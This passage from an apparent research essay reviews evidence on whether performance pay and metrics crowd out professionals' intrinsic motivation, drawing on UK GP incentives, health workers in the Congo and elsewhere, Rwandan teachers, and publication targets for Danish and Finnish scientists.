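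The cookie-tasting experiment weakens the case that payment readily destroys enjoyment. It has less bearing on conscience, because tasting cookies doesn't involve a sense of duty and the tasters were students doing something new.

### Paid workers and the highly motivated

Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, ran the same kind of test on people at work. A start-up had hired 39 workers through a marketing agency, at $18 an hour, to promote its mobile payment service at a five-hour street festival and persuade passers-by to register by text message. For one hour, 20 of them earned an extra $5 per registration, and they knew from the announcement that the bonus would last only that long. The agency never saw how many people each worker signed up, so the workers could slack off without much risk, but the researchers could still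 measure how hard they tried.

In the bonus hour these workers got 80 percent more registrations than the other 19, although they had been about 25 percent behind before it. In the hour after the bonus the two groups were level. Then the bonus group fell behind by about 75 percent in the fourth hour and 67 percent in the fifth. These percentages look large partly because the numbers were small by then. In the fourth hour the bonus group got roughly half a registration per worker, compared with two in the other group.

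Tiredness is the obvious rival explanation. In a survey afterwards, the bonus group didn't report being significantly more tired, but only 34 people answered, so a real difference could have gone undetected. The two groups also worked on different blocks of the street. Huffman and Bognanno think this made little difference because there were some 60,000 visitors. Some workers said they felt less motivated after the bonus, which supports crowding out, while a minority said they felt more motivated.

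This is better evidence about work than puzzles or cookies provide, but handing out promotions for an afternoon is still very different from practicing a profession. The same caution applies to the employee results in Cala and colleagues' data, which make up only 7 percent of the estimates, against 61 percent for students. Many jobs also don't involve the kind of commitment that keeps an engineer at a noisy pump. None of the experiments described here introduced a metric among people who had spent years in a profession, left it in place for years, and then removed it.

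Two findings suggest that the most conscientious and motivated people have the most to lose. At the festival, the drop after the bonus was largest among workers who scored high on conscientiousness in a personality test, though this result is exploratory and comes from very few people. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* measured motivation before, during and after an incentive in an experiment with members of the general public. A small payment worked as well as a large one while it lasted, but the large one strongly reduced motivation among those who had started with the most. If the same thing happens in a profession, the average effect across all staff will understate the damage, because most of it will fall on the people who used to do the unmeasured work.

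## Performance pay for British family doctors

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service (NHS) began paying family doctors partly by results, under a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The scheme provides much of the evidence that the experiments lack, because the NHS kept it for ten years before removing large parts of it in 2014 and all of it in Scotland in 2016. Researchers could follow the effects in the electronic records of millions of patients.

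### How the scheme paid

Family doctors in Britain, known as general practitioners (GPs), mostly own small practices that treat NHS patients under contract. The Quality and Outcomes Framework gave each practice points on well over a hundred indicators, 76 of which were clinical and covered ten chronic conditions, including diabetes, asthma and heart disease. One indicator was the share of heart patients whose last blood pressure reading was no higher than 150/90. On most clinical indicators, a practice earned nothing until it had treated a minimum share of its patients. It then earned more for each further patient, up to a maximum share.

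Roland, Campbell and colleagues (2006), in *Financial incentives to improve the quality of primary care in the UK*, put the scheme's payments at up to £42,000 a year for each GP and over £1 billion in total. According to Roland and Guthrie (2016), in *Quality and Outcomes Framework*, the scheme could at first add 25 percent to a practice's income. The NHS cut the share of income at stake to 15 percent in 2013, amid concern that the higher rate distorted clinical practice. The first year cost nearly £300 million more than the government had expected because it had underestimated how good GPs' care already was, so much of the money went to doctors for work they were already doing.

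On Frey's account, that is risky, but the scheme also met his main condition for preserving motivation. The doctors' union negotiated it for 18 months, and its members voted on it twice. The first indicators came largely from guidelines that GPs already accepted, and a doctor could exclude a patient for whom a target made no medical sense. Later indicators had less support. One paid GPs to give depressed patients a questionnaire, which many thought had little evidence behind it. Another paid practices to keep a register of obese patients, even if the register listed only one patient.

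Martin Roland, who had advised on the scheme's design, and his colleagues warned early on that the framework covered only a small part of a GP's day, and that good care in the unrewarded remainder would "continue to rely on professionalism". They cited Deci's work and worried that payment might weaken that professionalism, but they also thought that indicators drawn from doctors' own standards might strengthen it.

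Just before the payments began, researchers interviewed 20 GPs and surveyed 1,035. Most expected care for chronic conditions to improve, but 31 percent expected care for acute illness to get worse, and 36 percent expected the overall quality of care to fall. One GP complained that nobody could count "the caring element". Another hoped to carry on with everything else as before, because neglecting it "wouldn't be ethical".

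### Care that earned no points

The main study of unrewarded care, *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011), followed 148 English practices with 653,500 patients. It compared 23 activities that the framework rewarded with 19 that it did not, and projected where each would have been if it had kept improving at its earlier rate. Unrewarded care kept pace in the first year, but by 2006–07 it was significantly below its projected level, although it had still improved since 2001.

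The shortfall was small, with a median of 1.9 percentage points after three years, according to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, a review of research on the scheme (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). An activity that should have reached 70 percent of patients would have reached about 68 percent.

Some critics suspected that doctors were still providing unrewarded care but recording it less reliably. In a reply in The BMJ, Doran and his co-authors pointed out that most laboratory results download automatically into a practice's computer, so a doctor's recording habits can't affect whether they appear. They also noted that guidelines recommended every activity they studied, which makes it harder to argue that doctors were only dropping useless work.

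The shortfall was also uneven. In Ho and colleagues' breakdown, the median was 4.3 points for nine simple checks that fit into any appointment, but only 0.2 points for ten treatments. It was 5.0 points for seven activities related to cardiovascular disease, and close to zero for eleven related to most other illnesses. Effort substitution explains this fairly well. The framework rewarded many checks on cardiovascular patients, and a doctor who spends the appointment on those has less time for unrewarded ones. A general loss of concern ought to have affected patients with other illnesses too. But these groups of activities are small, and a doctor who is losing interest may well drop quick checks long before she stops prescribing drugs that a patient needs.

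Improvement in unrewarded care may also have been slowing for reasons unrelated to the scheme. Improvement gets harder once most patients already receive the care being measured, so a projection that continues the early rate will be too optimistic. Rewarded care also slipped back towards its projected level between the first and third years. If the slowdown affected both kinds of care, lost motivation and shifted effort may not explain all of the 1.9-point shortfall.

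In a few cases the scheme seems to have improved care it didn't pay for. Ho and colleagues describe studies in which practices also recorded more risk factors, and gave more advice on stopping smoking, for patients outside the rewarded groups. Motivational spillover would be expected to have the opposite effect. A nurse who has learned to ask diabetic patients about smoking may start asking everyone.

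None of these activities is what the worried GPs meant by caring. The nearest evidence comes from surveys in which patients reported more trouble seeing the same doctor each time. The change was small, and in the same years the government was pressing practices to offer faster appointments, which would have had a similar effect.

### What doctors and nurses thought of it

For *Impact of financial incentives on clinical autonomy and internal motivation* (2007), McDonald, Harrison and colleagues spent five months observing two English practices after the payments began. They studied 12 GPs, nine nurses and eight other staff. The scheme's aims had broad support, and the researchers found little sign that it had damaged the doctors' motivation. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, staff were uneasy about the computer templates that specified what to record, but they worried most about how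 colleagues now monitored one another. Some doctors had become "chasers", responsible for the practice's score, and others were the "chased".

*Incentives and control in primary health care* (McDonald, Harrison and Checkland, 2008), a further paper on two practices, reports more discontent in the practice that watched its staff more closely, and more among nurses than doctors. This fits Frey's idea that control does more harm when it comes from someone close by. The nurses' position also resembles that of someone filling in a compulsory form. They did much of the new work, while the GPs who owned the practices kept most of the money, so the nurses were subject to the control but felt little of the price effect. But they may have been unhappy because they thought this was unfair, while still caring as much as ever about their patients.

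A study of two practices over five months can't show much about a profession, and other interview research is more negative. *A pay for performance scheme in primary care*, a synthesis of such research, found that most papers described a loss of clinical autonomy and professionalism. Some staff also felt micromanaged by people above them. However, *'Just another incentive scheme'*, an interview study of a local version of the framework, found that some staff felt it legitimised their own wish to improve patients' health, which sounds like crowding in. One manager at a practice in a deprived area said that the work was worth doing for the money even if staff didn't fully believe in its clinical benefit.

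*What did we learn from 12 years of QOF?* (Guthrie and Tang, 2016) reports that GPs' job satisfaction rose when the new contract began and later fell back to its starting level. The fall may not reflect crowding out, because GPs' pay followed a similar path. By the end, their real income was 18.4 percent below its 2005–06 peak. Their satisfaction with hours and recognition fell as well, and a doctor can be unhappy with her job and still worry about her patients.

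### Patients beyond the paid maximum

In *The Effect of an Increase in the Rate of Payment*, a paper for the Office of Health Economics, Feng, Farrar and colleagues (2011) tried to measure doctors' intrinsic motivation by the share of patients they treated beyond the point at which each indicator stopped paying. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with a condition and the payments stop at 90. If it treats 95, it has treated five of the ten patients who bring in no extra money, so its intrinsic motivation on this measure is 0.5.

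In April 2005 the value of a point rose from £75 to £124.64. Feng and colleagues compared 869 Scottish practices before and after the rise, using 39 indicators. For each extra pound paid per patient on an indicator, the treatment rate among patients for whom practices were not paid fell by 0.116 percentage points. Practices also became slightly more likely to reach the maximum for which they were paid, and the overall share of patients treated rose. The researchers concluded that the higher payment had worked but crowded out intrinsic motivation.

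The effect is tiny. The average payment per patient rose by about £5, which would lower the measure by a little over half a percentage point. The study's estimates imply that the measure rose by about 12 points between the two years, because practices were treating more patients of every kind. Every practice got the higher rate at the same time, so the researchers had to compare indicators on which the payment rose a lot with indicators on which it rose less, and this comparison would not show an effect that was the same across all indicators.

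Results also varied by disease. Higher payments were associated with less unpaid work for heart disease, diabetes and stroke, but with more for epilepsy and chronic lung disease. A loss of professional concern is very unlikely to explain this difference, unless GPs felt differently about being paid for different illnesses.

Even a larger fall would not have shown that doctors cared less, because a higher rate for paid work also increases the income a practice loses by doing unpaid work. Feng and colleagues include this lost income in their model and acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from a change in how much satisfaction doctors get from unpaid work. The fall is therefore as consistent with effort substitution as with crowding out. Some practices may also have treated extra patients only to be sure of reaching the maximum, and in many of them nurses did the treating.

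### When the payments stopped

The first withdrawals of payment did almost no harm. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) tracked eight indicators in the records of 644 practices with 13.8 million patients. Two indicators lost their payments in 2006 and six in 2011. Five of those six showed no significant change over the following year. The sixth, cholesterol checks for heart patients, fell 1.2 percentage points below its expected level, equivalent to two to three patients in an average practice.

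Most of these activities still earned money indirectly, though. A practice no longer received points for measuring a diabetic patient's blood pressure, but it did for keeping that pressure under control, and a patient without a reading counted as a failure. The most informative case is flu vaccination for people with asthma, because no other payment covered about two-thirds of them. Their vaccination rate stayed between 78 and 79 percent throughout the study, including the six years after the payment ended, even though new evidence had raised doubts about the vaccine's value for these patients. Crowding out would not predict this, but the steady rate isn't good evidence of conscientiousness either, because practices had probably got used to calling these patients in every autumn.

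The 2014 withdrawals were much larger. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018), Mark Minchin, Martin Roland and colleagues examined 12 indicators that lost their payments, using data from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Within a year, recorded care fell on all 12 indicators but barely changed on six that kept their payments. The share of patients with high blood pressure who were recorded as receiving lifestyle advice fell by 62.3 percentage points.

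Many doctors had probably been ticking the box after a very brief word with the patient, or no longer bothered to tick it. It is unlikely that they abruptly stopped advising so many patients. But thyroid tests, which are recorded automatically, also fell by 12.1 points, so patients did lose some real care. The Jersey Evening Post, reporting on the same research, gives a fall after three years of 9.2 points for thyroid tests and 37.5 points for a blood sugar test in people with serious mental illness.

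Scotland's exit in 2016 is the clearest test, because England kept the scheme and provides a comparison. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, followed 16 indicators for three years in nearly all practices in both countries. After one year, 12 indicators were significantly lower in Scotland than expected from the English trend, and after three years 10 were. The size of each drop depended heavily on how the information entered the record.

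| Indicator in Scotland | How it reaches the record | Change after three years, compared with England (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −40.2 |
| Foot screening in diabetes | Staff tick a box | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure control (6 indicators) | Staff enter the reading | −10.4 to −18.5 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes (3 indicators) | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −2.1 to −5.0 |
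| Flu vaccination (4 indicators) | Staff record the vaccination | −2.4 to −3.9 (not significant) |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | Prescription, usually electronic | −1.4 (not significant) |

A doctor who measures a patient's blood pressure can type the result into her notes, where colleagues will see it, without entering it in the separate field that the indicator counts. Once the payments ended, doctors had little reason to fill in that field. Morales and colleagues therefore give most weight to blood sugar and treatment, and conclude that ending the scheme probably harmed care itself slightly. They can't rule out a larger loss in foot screening and care planning, time-consuming tasks that a busy practice might well drop.

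### Gains and losses compared

Ho and colleagues reviewed this research and found 30 studies, 11 of which had enough data to estimate how far care moved from its earlier trend. They report the median change for each kind of indicator rather than a single average effect, because they saw no reason why paying for a flu vaccination should have the same effect as paying for a foot examination.

| Kind of care | Payment introduced: after 1 year | After 3 years | Payment withdrawn: after 1 year | After 3 years |
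|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewarded indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple checks, such as taking blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex checks, such as diabetic foot screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

(The figures are percentage points above or below the earlier trend.)

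In the first year, 74 of 83 indicators did better than their earlier trend predicted, but by the third year only 40 of 72 did. Indicators that started low gained most, as they had the most room to improve. Hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent also fell for the conditions in the scheme, but deaths fell no faster than in comparable countries.

The gains and losses in the table cover different indicators, so although the losses appear much larger, they do not show that payment left doctors less willing to do the work than before it began, which would be strong evidence of crowding out. Before 2004, nobody regularly recorded some of the complex checks, such as advice to women with epilepsy who might become pregnant, so the table shows a loss for these but no gain to compare it with.

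Ho and colleagues also compared 14 groups of similar indicators that had data for both the start and the end of payment. The median gain three years after payment began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9. The loss is still larger, but the two figures have different starting points.

Suppose 60 percent of patients received some check before the scheme, and the share was rising by four points a year. On that trend, it would reach 72 percent after three years. If the scheme brought it to 73.4 percent, Ho and colleagues would count a gain of 1.4 points, although the share had risen by 13.4. If it later levelled off at 85 percent and then dropped to 81.1 when the payments ended, they would count a loss of 3.9 points, even though far more patients would still be getting the check than before the scheme.

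It would be wrong to conclude that doctors in this example care less than they did in 2004. Extending the old trend to the end of the payments wouldn't help, because after ten years it would predict that every patient got the check. Ho and colleagues had to leave out 11 indicators at the three-year mark because the projections exceeded 100 percent. For most indicators, then, the records show that care fell from a stable level when payment ended, but not whether it fell below where it would have been without the scheme.

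The clearest case of performance falling below its starting level comes from a separate English scheme that paid GPs to screen patients for problem drinking. Morales and colleagues report that screening did not increase when the payments began in 2008, and that it quickly dropped below its 2008 level when they ended in 2015. Crowding out would explain this well. Doctors may also have decided, after seven years in which payment had failed to increase screening, that it wasn't worth their time. As with much of the other evidence here, they may also have kept screening and only stopped recording it.

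### Lost motivation or moved effort

The most direct of the three tests for lost motivation would be to check whether unrewarded care recovered after the payments ended. Scotland was a good place for this test because it dropped the scheme partly to give doctors more time for patients. But Morales and colleagues had no data on unrewarded care, so their study could not answer the question.

Care that was formerly rewarded is a poor test of crowding out, because losing the payment would be enough to make it decline. The English withdrawals of 2014 are especially hard to interpret, because practices could move their time to the indicators that still earned payment. Scotland removed the whole scheme, so no scored work was left to compete for time. If ten years or more of payment had badly damaged GPs' concern for patients, drug treatment and blood sugar control ought to have suffered noticeably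 there. They fell by at most five points. This is reassuring, but prescribing for a heart patient is a basic duty, so it is weak evidence about the extra care that a doctor could skip unnoticed.

Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, studied Tower Hamlets, an east London borough where local health officials let practices leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one meant to encourage more holistic care. Of 36 practices, 29 left, and performance on the national indicators then fell by a small but significant amount. GPs who had come to care only about the points would have had little reason to leave, unless they expected to earn the money more easily under the local scheme.

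No study looked at what GPs did with spare time, probably because they had so little of it. The timing of the shortfall in unrewarded care is weak evidence against effort substitution, which should have been worst in the first year, when practices were working hardest to raise their scores. Unrewarded care held up that year and fell behind later. A gradual loss of concern would fit this timing better, but so would a general slowdown. Another possibility is that the extra nurses and clerks whom practices hired in preparation were enough to cover the new work at first but not later.

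Staff who were asked about their motives gave mixed answers. They complained more about control, paperwork and lost autonomy than about no longer caring. Their answers are consistent with some crowding out, particularly among nurses, but nobody measured the same people's motivation before and after the scheme.

The evidence suggests that effort substitution caused most of the small loss in unrewarded care. The measured shortfall was about two percentage points after three years and was concentrated where rewarded checks competed for the same appointment. Some of it may have been a slowdown that would have happened anyway. Crowding out could account for a share of the shortfall, but the data are not enough to determine how much. The large falls after the incentives were withdrawn came mainly from the price effect and from changes in what staff recorded. Any further loss of motivation among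 GPs would have been in work that the records don't cover, such as listening to a patient who had come about something else.

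## Teachers, health workers, civil servants and scientists under metrics

The evidence on British family doctors came mainly from patients' records. In other professions, researchers have also asked people what they value in their work, given them a chance to donate money, and counted how many still turned up after an incentive ended. Their results differ considerably.

### Health workers in the Congo and elsewhere

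From 2010 to 2012, the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo tested a new way of funding clinics in Haut-Katanga, a district in the south-east. The trial covered 96 health areas with 152 facilities (Huillery and Seban, 2017, *Money for Nothing*). A random draw decided whether the clinics in each area received a fixed sum based on their staff or a payment for each patient who used certain services, such as vaccination and prenatal care. Both groups received the same total, about half of a typical clinic's income, so any difference between them should have come from the incentive and not from extra money.

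The incentive made staff work harder. On surprise visits, 65 percent were at work in clinics paid per patient, compared with 58 percent in clinics with fixed payments. Clinics paid per patient ran 106 preventive sessions a year for the rewarded services, compared with 74, and no fewer sessions for the unrewarded ones. But only 44 percent of people in their areas had used a clinic in the past year, compared with 50 percent in the areas with fixed payments. Staff had lowered their fees and publicised their services more, and Huillery and Seban suspect that people took this as a sign of poor quality. The clinics lost income, and according to their heads, staff pay was 34 percent lower.

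The researchers then asked health workers to name the main advantage and the main disadvantage of their job. Half of those under the incentive mentioned pay or material comfort, compared with 38 percent of the others. In the published paper, Huillery and Seban (2021) conclude that intrinsic motivation fell. But workers could name only one advantage, so those who chose pay had to leave out any other they valued. Lower pay could also have made money more important to the staff. Huillery and Seban reply that workers unhappy with their pay would list it as a disadvantage, whereas the clearer increase was in the share listing it as an advantage, from 11 to 19 percent. This is a fair point, although the share listing it as a disadvantage also rose, from 29 to 34 percent, and that rise could be due to chance.

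The best evidence of crowding out came after the government stopped paying both groups. Attendance stayed at 57 percent in the clinics that had received fixed payments, but fell from 65 to 45 percent in the others. This resembles Deci's result with puzzles. However, the staff who attended less were also earning less by then. Before the trial, 30 percent of health workers in the district had a second job, so some of the missing staff may have been earning money elsewhere.

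Performance pay showed little sign of harming health workers' motivation in six other countries. Lamba, Friedman and Kandpal (2025), in *The effect of performance-based financing interventions on health worker motivation*, analysed national pilots in Cameroon, the Kyrgyz Republic, Nigeria, Tajikistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The pilots paid facilities and staff for the quantity and quality of care, and also provided supervision and more control over budgets. Compared with facilities that carried on as usual, motivation rose by about half a standard deviation in Nigeria and the Kyrgyz Republic and did not clearly change in the other four countries. Job satisfaction rose everywhere except Cameroon, apparently because buildings, equipment and supplies of medicine improved.

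In Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia, another group of facilities received money, supervision and control over their budgets without a link to performance. Their staff were about as motivated as those under the incentive. This suggests that the link to performance had little effect on motivation, and that much of the benefit came from the money, supervision and budget control.

These averages could still hide some crowding out. The questionnaires mixed intrinsic and outside motives, so Lamba and colleagues looked separately at the answers closest to intrinsic motivation. In Nigeria, pride and confidence in being a health worker rose by 0.38 standard deviations, and no country showed a clear fall on comparable questions. But among doctors and other staff in Tajikistan who weren't nurses or midwives, overall motivation fell by 0.65. The researchers usually interviewed different people at the start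 and the end, so they couldn't tell whether individuals had changed or the less motivated had left. Lohmann (2016) had expected such mixed results, arguing that the effect would depend on a scheme's design and how health workers perceived it.

### Rwandan teachers and the effect on who applies

An incentive can lower the average concern in a profession without making any individual care less, because it can affect who joins and who leaves. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) separated this selection effect from the effect on how people work.

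For a study in Rwanda, researchers divided six districts' primary school teaching vacancies for 2016 into 18 labour markets by district and subject. In some markets, chosen at random, advertisements promised 100,000 francs, about 15 percent of a year's salary, to the best-performing fifth of teachers. In others, they promised every teacher 20,000 francs, which cost the same overall. After the new teachers had started work, the researchers held a second random draw, without warning, to decide which contract each of 164 schools would use. All new teachers also received 80,000 francs for staying the year, so that nobody would lose money from the change. The researchers could then compare people who had answered different advertisements but worked under the same contract.

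On arrival, each teacher received 2,000 francs to keep or spend on notebooks and pens for pupils. Those who had answered the advertisement for performance pay gave away a share about 10 percentage points smaller. But these teachers were no worse than the others at attending school or preparing lessons, and their pupils learned at least as much. Working under performance pay raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations in the second year, and teachers under it were no more likely to quit. In an earlier draft, Leaver and colleagues report that 78 percent of more than 1,300 teachers liked the idea of such bonuses.

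This is good evidence that performance pay need not make teaching worse, but the researchers mostly measured what the bonus rewarded. A teacher who gives less to her pupils in a game might also be less willing to sit with an upset child after school, which no one recorded. Or she may give less in the game because she needs the money more.

Leaver and colleagues also give a simple model of selection. A teacher chooses her effort, e, which lowers her payoff by e² but gives her satisfaction worth τe, where τ is how much she cares about teaching. Each unit of effort produces θ units of measured output, where θ is her skill. In the example below, which simplifies their bonus, another job is worth 10 to either of two candidates. The school offers either a fixed wage of 9 or a wage of 7 plus 1 for each unit of measured output. On fixed pay, the best effort is τ/2 and the job is worth 9 + τ²/4. On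 performance pay, the best effort is (τ + θ)/2 and the job is worth 7 + (τ + θ)²/4.

| Candidate | Concern (τ) | Skill (θ) | Value of job on fixed pay | Value of job on performance pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted teacher | 2.2 | 1 | 10.21 | 9.56 |
| Skilful teacher | 1 | 3 | 9.25 | 11.00 |

Fixed pay attracts only the devoted teacher, and performance pay only the skilful one. Switching to performance pay therefore lowers the average concern at the school from 2.2 to 1, although neither teacher has changed. If the school then went back to fixed pay, the skilful teacher would reduce her effort to 0.5, less than half the 1.1 the devoted teacher would have put in. An observer comparing the school before and after the scheme could easily mistake this for crowding out. The Rwandan recruits didn't follow this pattern exactly, because performance pay attracted less generous people but not more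 skilled ones.

Several economists have argued that raising wages can have a similar effect, because motivated people will accept less money and a higher wage mainly adds applicants who wouldn't do the job for its own sake. Barigozzi and Burani (2013), in *Intrinsic Motivation in the Labor Market*, disagree. In their model, an employer can offer several combinations of work and pay, and motivated people choose the more demanding ones, which also pay more. A hospital might, for example, let nurses choose between part-time work and paid overtime. Rebitzer and Taylor (2010), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives*, likewise suggest that organisations with a strong mission may design their pay to attract people who share it.

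Leaver and colleagues review field studies with mixed results on whether financial rewards put off motivated workers. In Mexico, higher salaries attracted civil service applicants who were both more skilled and more motivated. In Uganda, the prospect of higher earnings put off public-spirited applicants for work as village health promoters, and those who took the job worked less hard and left sooner. In Washington, DC, linking teachers' pay to their performance led low performers to quit, and their replacements did better on measures such as pupils' test scores. Those measures reveal little about whether the city also lost teachers who were good at something else.

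Motivation can also fall when people start a job that has no new metric. Jacobsen (2012), in *Management interventions and motivation crowding effects in public service provision*, a dissertation on Danish public services, describes a study of 210 physiotherapy students who moved into their first jobs. Their wish to serve the public dropped in public clinics and dropped twice as much in private ones. He calls this a "reality shock", since new staff often find they can't help patients as much as they had hoped. A researcher who followed young employees under a new metric without a comparison group could wrongly blame the metric for such a drop.

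### Monitoring in the Nigerian civil service

Government offices that control their staff closely often get worse results. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, combined independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of how the responsible offices managed their staff. Offices that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer, by 14 percent in the working paper version. Across all offices, 38 percent of projects never started.

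Frey's theory could explain this pattern, but Rasul and Rogger explain it differently. Officials have many tasks, and the incentives were badly targeted, so officials could easily put effort into the wrong ones. Managers also relied partly on their own opinion of each official, which may reward officials for pleasing their managers instead of finishing projects. Both explanations could be true even if no official had lost motivation, and the project records don't measure motivation. Managers may also monitor staff more closely because projects are already failing. In a later report on Ghana, Rasul (2017) describes the Nigerian results as partial correlations, which account for some other differences between offices but don't establish cause.

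### The case against ranking scientists

Of these professions, scientists most resemble alignment researchers. They choose many of their own questions, and it may take years to tell whether an answer was important. They also tend to care about their subject long before anyone pays them to study it, so they may have a lot of intrinsic motivation to lose.

The economists Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey argue that universities shouldn't manage researchers using rankings based on publications and citations. In their view, good researchers have a "taste for science", and rankings replace it with a "taste for publication". They would prefer universities to choose researchers carefully, train them in the norms of their field, and then largely trust them, using awards and occasional evaluations instead of constantly counting publications and citations.

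Their argument combines effort substitution with crowding out. Suppose a biologist splits one paper into three because the hiring committee will count them. She may be as curious as ever but need the job. The case for crowding out would be stronger if she kept splitting papers after she had a permanent post and no longer needed a longer list.

Promotions offer a rough test. *Professors Respond to Incentives*, a blog post by Foss (2010), summarises a comparison of American and German academics based on their online CVs. The Americans published more in the years before promotion to full professor and less afterwards. The researchers had predicted a larger rise before promotion in the United States, because academic pay varies less in Germany. This looks like an ordinary price effect. Some of the later fall could be lost motivation, but new professors may also take on administrative work, or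 use their security to start a difficult project that produces no papers for five years, which Osterloh and Frey would presumably welcome.

Defenders of rankings can reply that judgement by colleagues has faults too. Without a public record of publications, a committee may favour people it knows, and a talented researcher from an obscure university may have no good way to prove herself. Osterloh and Frey's alternative also depends on choosing the right people at the start, which requires some evidence of past work, so a committee may well end up counting publications again. A ranking used only for hiring should still interfere less with daily research than one that affects pay every year.

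### Publication targets in Denmark and Finland

Lotte Bøgh Andersen and Thomas Pallesen tested Frey's theory by studying publication bonuses at 162 Danish research units, made up of 17 government institutes and parts of ten universities. The bonuses increased publication more where staff considered them more supportive, and output was lower where staff saw them as controlling. Jacobsen cites their 2008 study as evidence that whether an incentive crowds motivation in or out depends on how people perceive it.

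That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. Andersen and Pallesen counted publications but did not measure motivation. They learned how staff saw the bonuses by asking union representatives, some of whom answered for more than one unit. Researchers who already publish a lot will tend to like a bonus for publishing. If so, high output could have led them to see the bonus as supportive, rather than that view of the bonus leading them to publish more.

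Jacobsen reports a related study of five similar university departments over ten years. In the first year, none formally required staff to publish in international journals. From the second year they all did, some with threats of punishment. The number of articles depended more on how staff saw the requirement than on how strict it was. He had expected perception to change the effect of strictness, but perception affected output on its own, whether the requirement was strict or mild. He takes this to mean that the introduction of a requirement matters more than its severity. With only five departments, though, staff who disliked the rule may have been unhappy with their managers for other reasons. He also acknowledges that a target may raise output just by directing people's attention.

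Interviews and survey data from Danish universities gave no sign that the national publication indicator had changed what motivates researchers in general. However, it may have made them less intrinsically motivated in their current jobs because the work gave them less of what they wanted. If so, their motivation might recover in a different job, and the remedy would be to change the working conditions rather than replace the researchers with people who seem keener.

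Researchers also don't respond to every metric. Wien, Dorch and Larsen studied Danish performance measures that reward universities for publishing together, and found no noticeable rise in collaboration. This counts against the common assumption that scientists immediately adapt to any metric. A reward for a university may have little effect on a researcher who never sees the money, and a small incentive isn't enough to find a good co-author at another university.

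Finland allows a comparison between rewards for institutions and rewards for individuals. *Publishing for pay*, a proposal for a 2026 conference, describes a system, coordinated by the Federation of Finnish Learned Societies, that rates journals and book publishers from 0 to 3. The national funding formula uses these ratings, and in 2023 it gave universities just under €280 million for their publications. Since 2017, two universities have also paid salary bonuses to researchers who publish. The proposal compares publishing at these two universities and a third between 2015 and 2024. Preliminary results show some change in publications with the top two ratings, mostly within particular disciplines.

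The third university is also the only one in Finland that doesn't use the national ratings to divide money among its own departments. If the two universities with bonuses publish more in top journals, the cause could therefore be the personal bonus or the pressure on departmental budgets. The proposal also measures only output, so even a clear increase wouldn't show what happened to researchers' motivation. It cites earlier studies in which salary bonuses increased publication, but also a 2025 study by Munrow and colleagues that suggests the opposite.

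### When staff feel controlled

Some of Jacobsen's other studies measured motivation directly. Danish law requires teachers to write a plan for each pupil in every subject. Some teachers found the plans helpful, while others saw them as a way of checking up on teachers. Teachers who considered the plans more controlling scored lower on all six measures of motivation. The link was strongest for enjoyment of the work and weakest for compassion. This could matter for safety, because someone who no longer enjoys a task may still do it for the people it protects.

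A survey taken at one time can't show whether metrics made teachers unhappy or unhappy teachers were more likely to dislike metrics. Jacobsen's study of physiotherapists partly addresses this problem. Some of the physiotherapists had a small part of their pay tied to a performance agreement. In this group, those who saw performance pay as controlling had less intrinsic motivation and less of most types of public service motivation. Among physiotherapists without an agreement, the link was mostly absent, although a weaker one remained for intrinsic motivation. If unhappy people simply disliked performance pay, the link should have been more similar in the two groups. But the physiotherapists weren't assigned to the agreements at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

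Managers can partly influence how staff see a metric. Jacobsen found that teachers considered the pupil plans more controlling when their principal enforced them more strictly than other rules. Strict enforcement on its own made no clear difference. He suggests that teachers who are used to freedom notice its loss, while those whose principal is always strict expect strict enforcement. Herz and Zihlmann's experiment, in which control did harm when it began partway through a job, fits this explanation. If he is right, researchers who have always chosen their own work would be at particular risk from a sudden, strictly enforced target.

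### Conditions that make harm more likely

Workers with spare time can do more of the rewarded work without dropping the work that isn't measured. Health workers in Haut-Katanga had spare time before the trial, when they saw only about seven patients a day. British family doctors had much less.

How a metric divides rewards among tasks also matters. For four years of an eight-year period, Danish authorities paid physiotherapists less for treating disabled patients than for treating other patients. Jacobsen's data on 9,556 physiotherapists show that disabled patients received considerably fewer treatments while the fee for treating them was lower. The Rwandan bonus covered most of what a teacher does. Half of it depended on pupils' learning, with progress by weak pupils counting as well as progress by strong ones. The rest depended on attendance, lesson plans and observed teaching. Researchers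 and officials developed the bonus together and tested it for a year. Such a metric is possible because people broadly agree on what good teaching includes. It would be much harder to design one for research that aims to find problems nobody has thought of.

Staff also need to know how to reach the target. The Congolese health workers worked harder to attract patients, but they had probably not been trained to do so, and their price cuts backfired. They ended up with fewer patients and less money, which could discourage anyone. A well-meant safety target could discourage staff in the same way if it rewarded results they had no reliable way to produce.

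Finally, a metric may seem harmless, or even motivating, because of the resources that come with it. Staff in the six national pilots got better equipment and medicines as well as performance pay, while staff in Haut-Katanga lost income. To isolate the metric's effect, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same resources without the metric. Huillery and Seban had such a group, as did Lamba and colleagues in three of their six countries, but the studies of Danish researchers did not.

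## When compliance replaces safety work in hazardous industries

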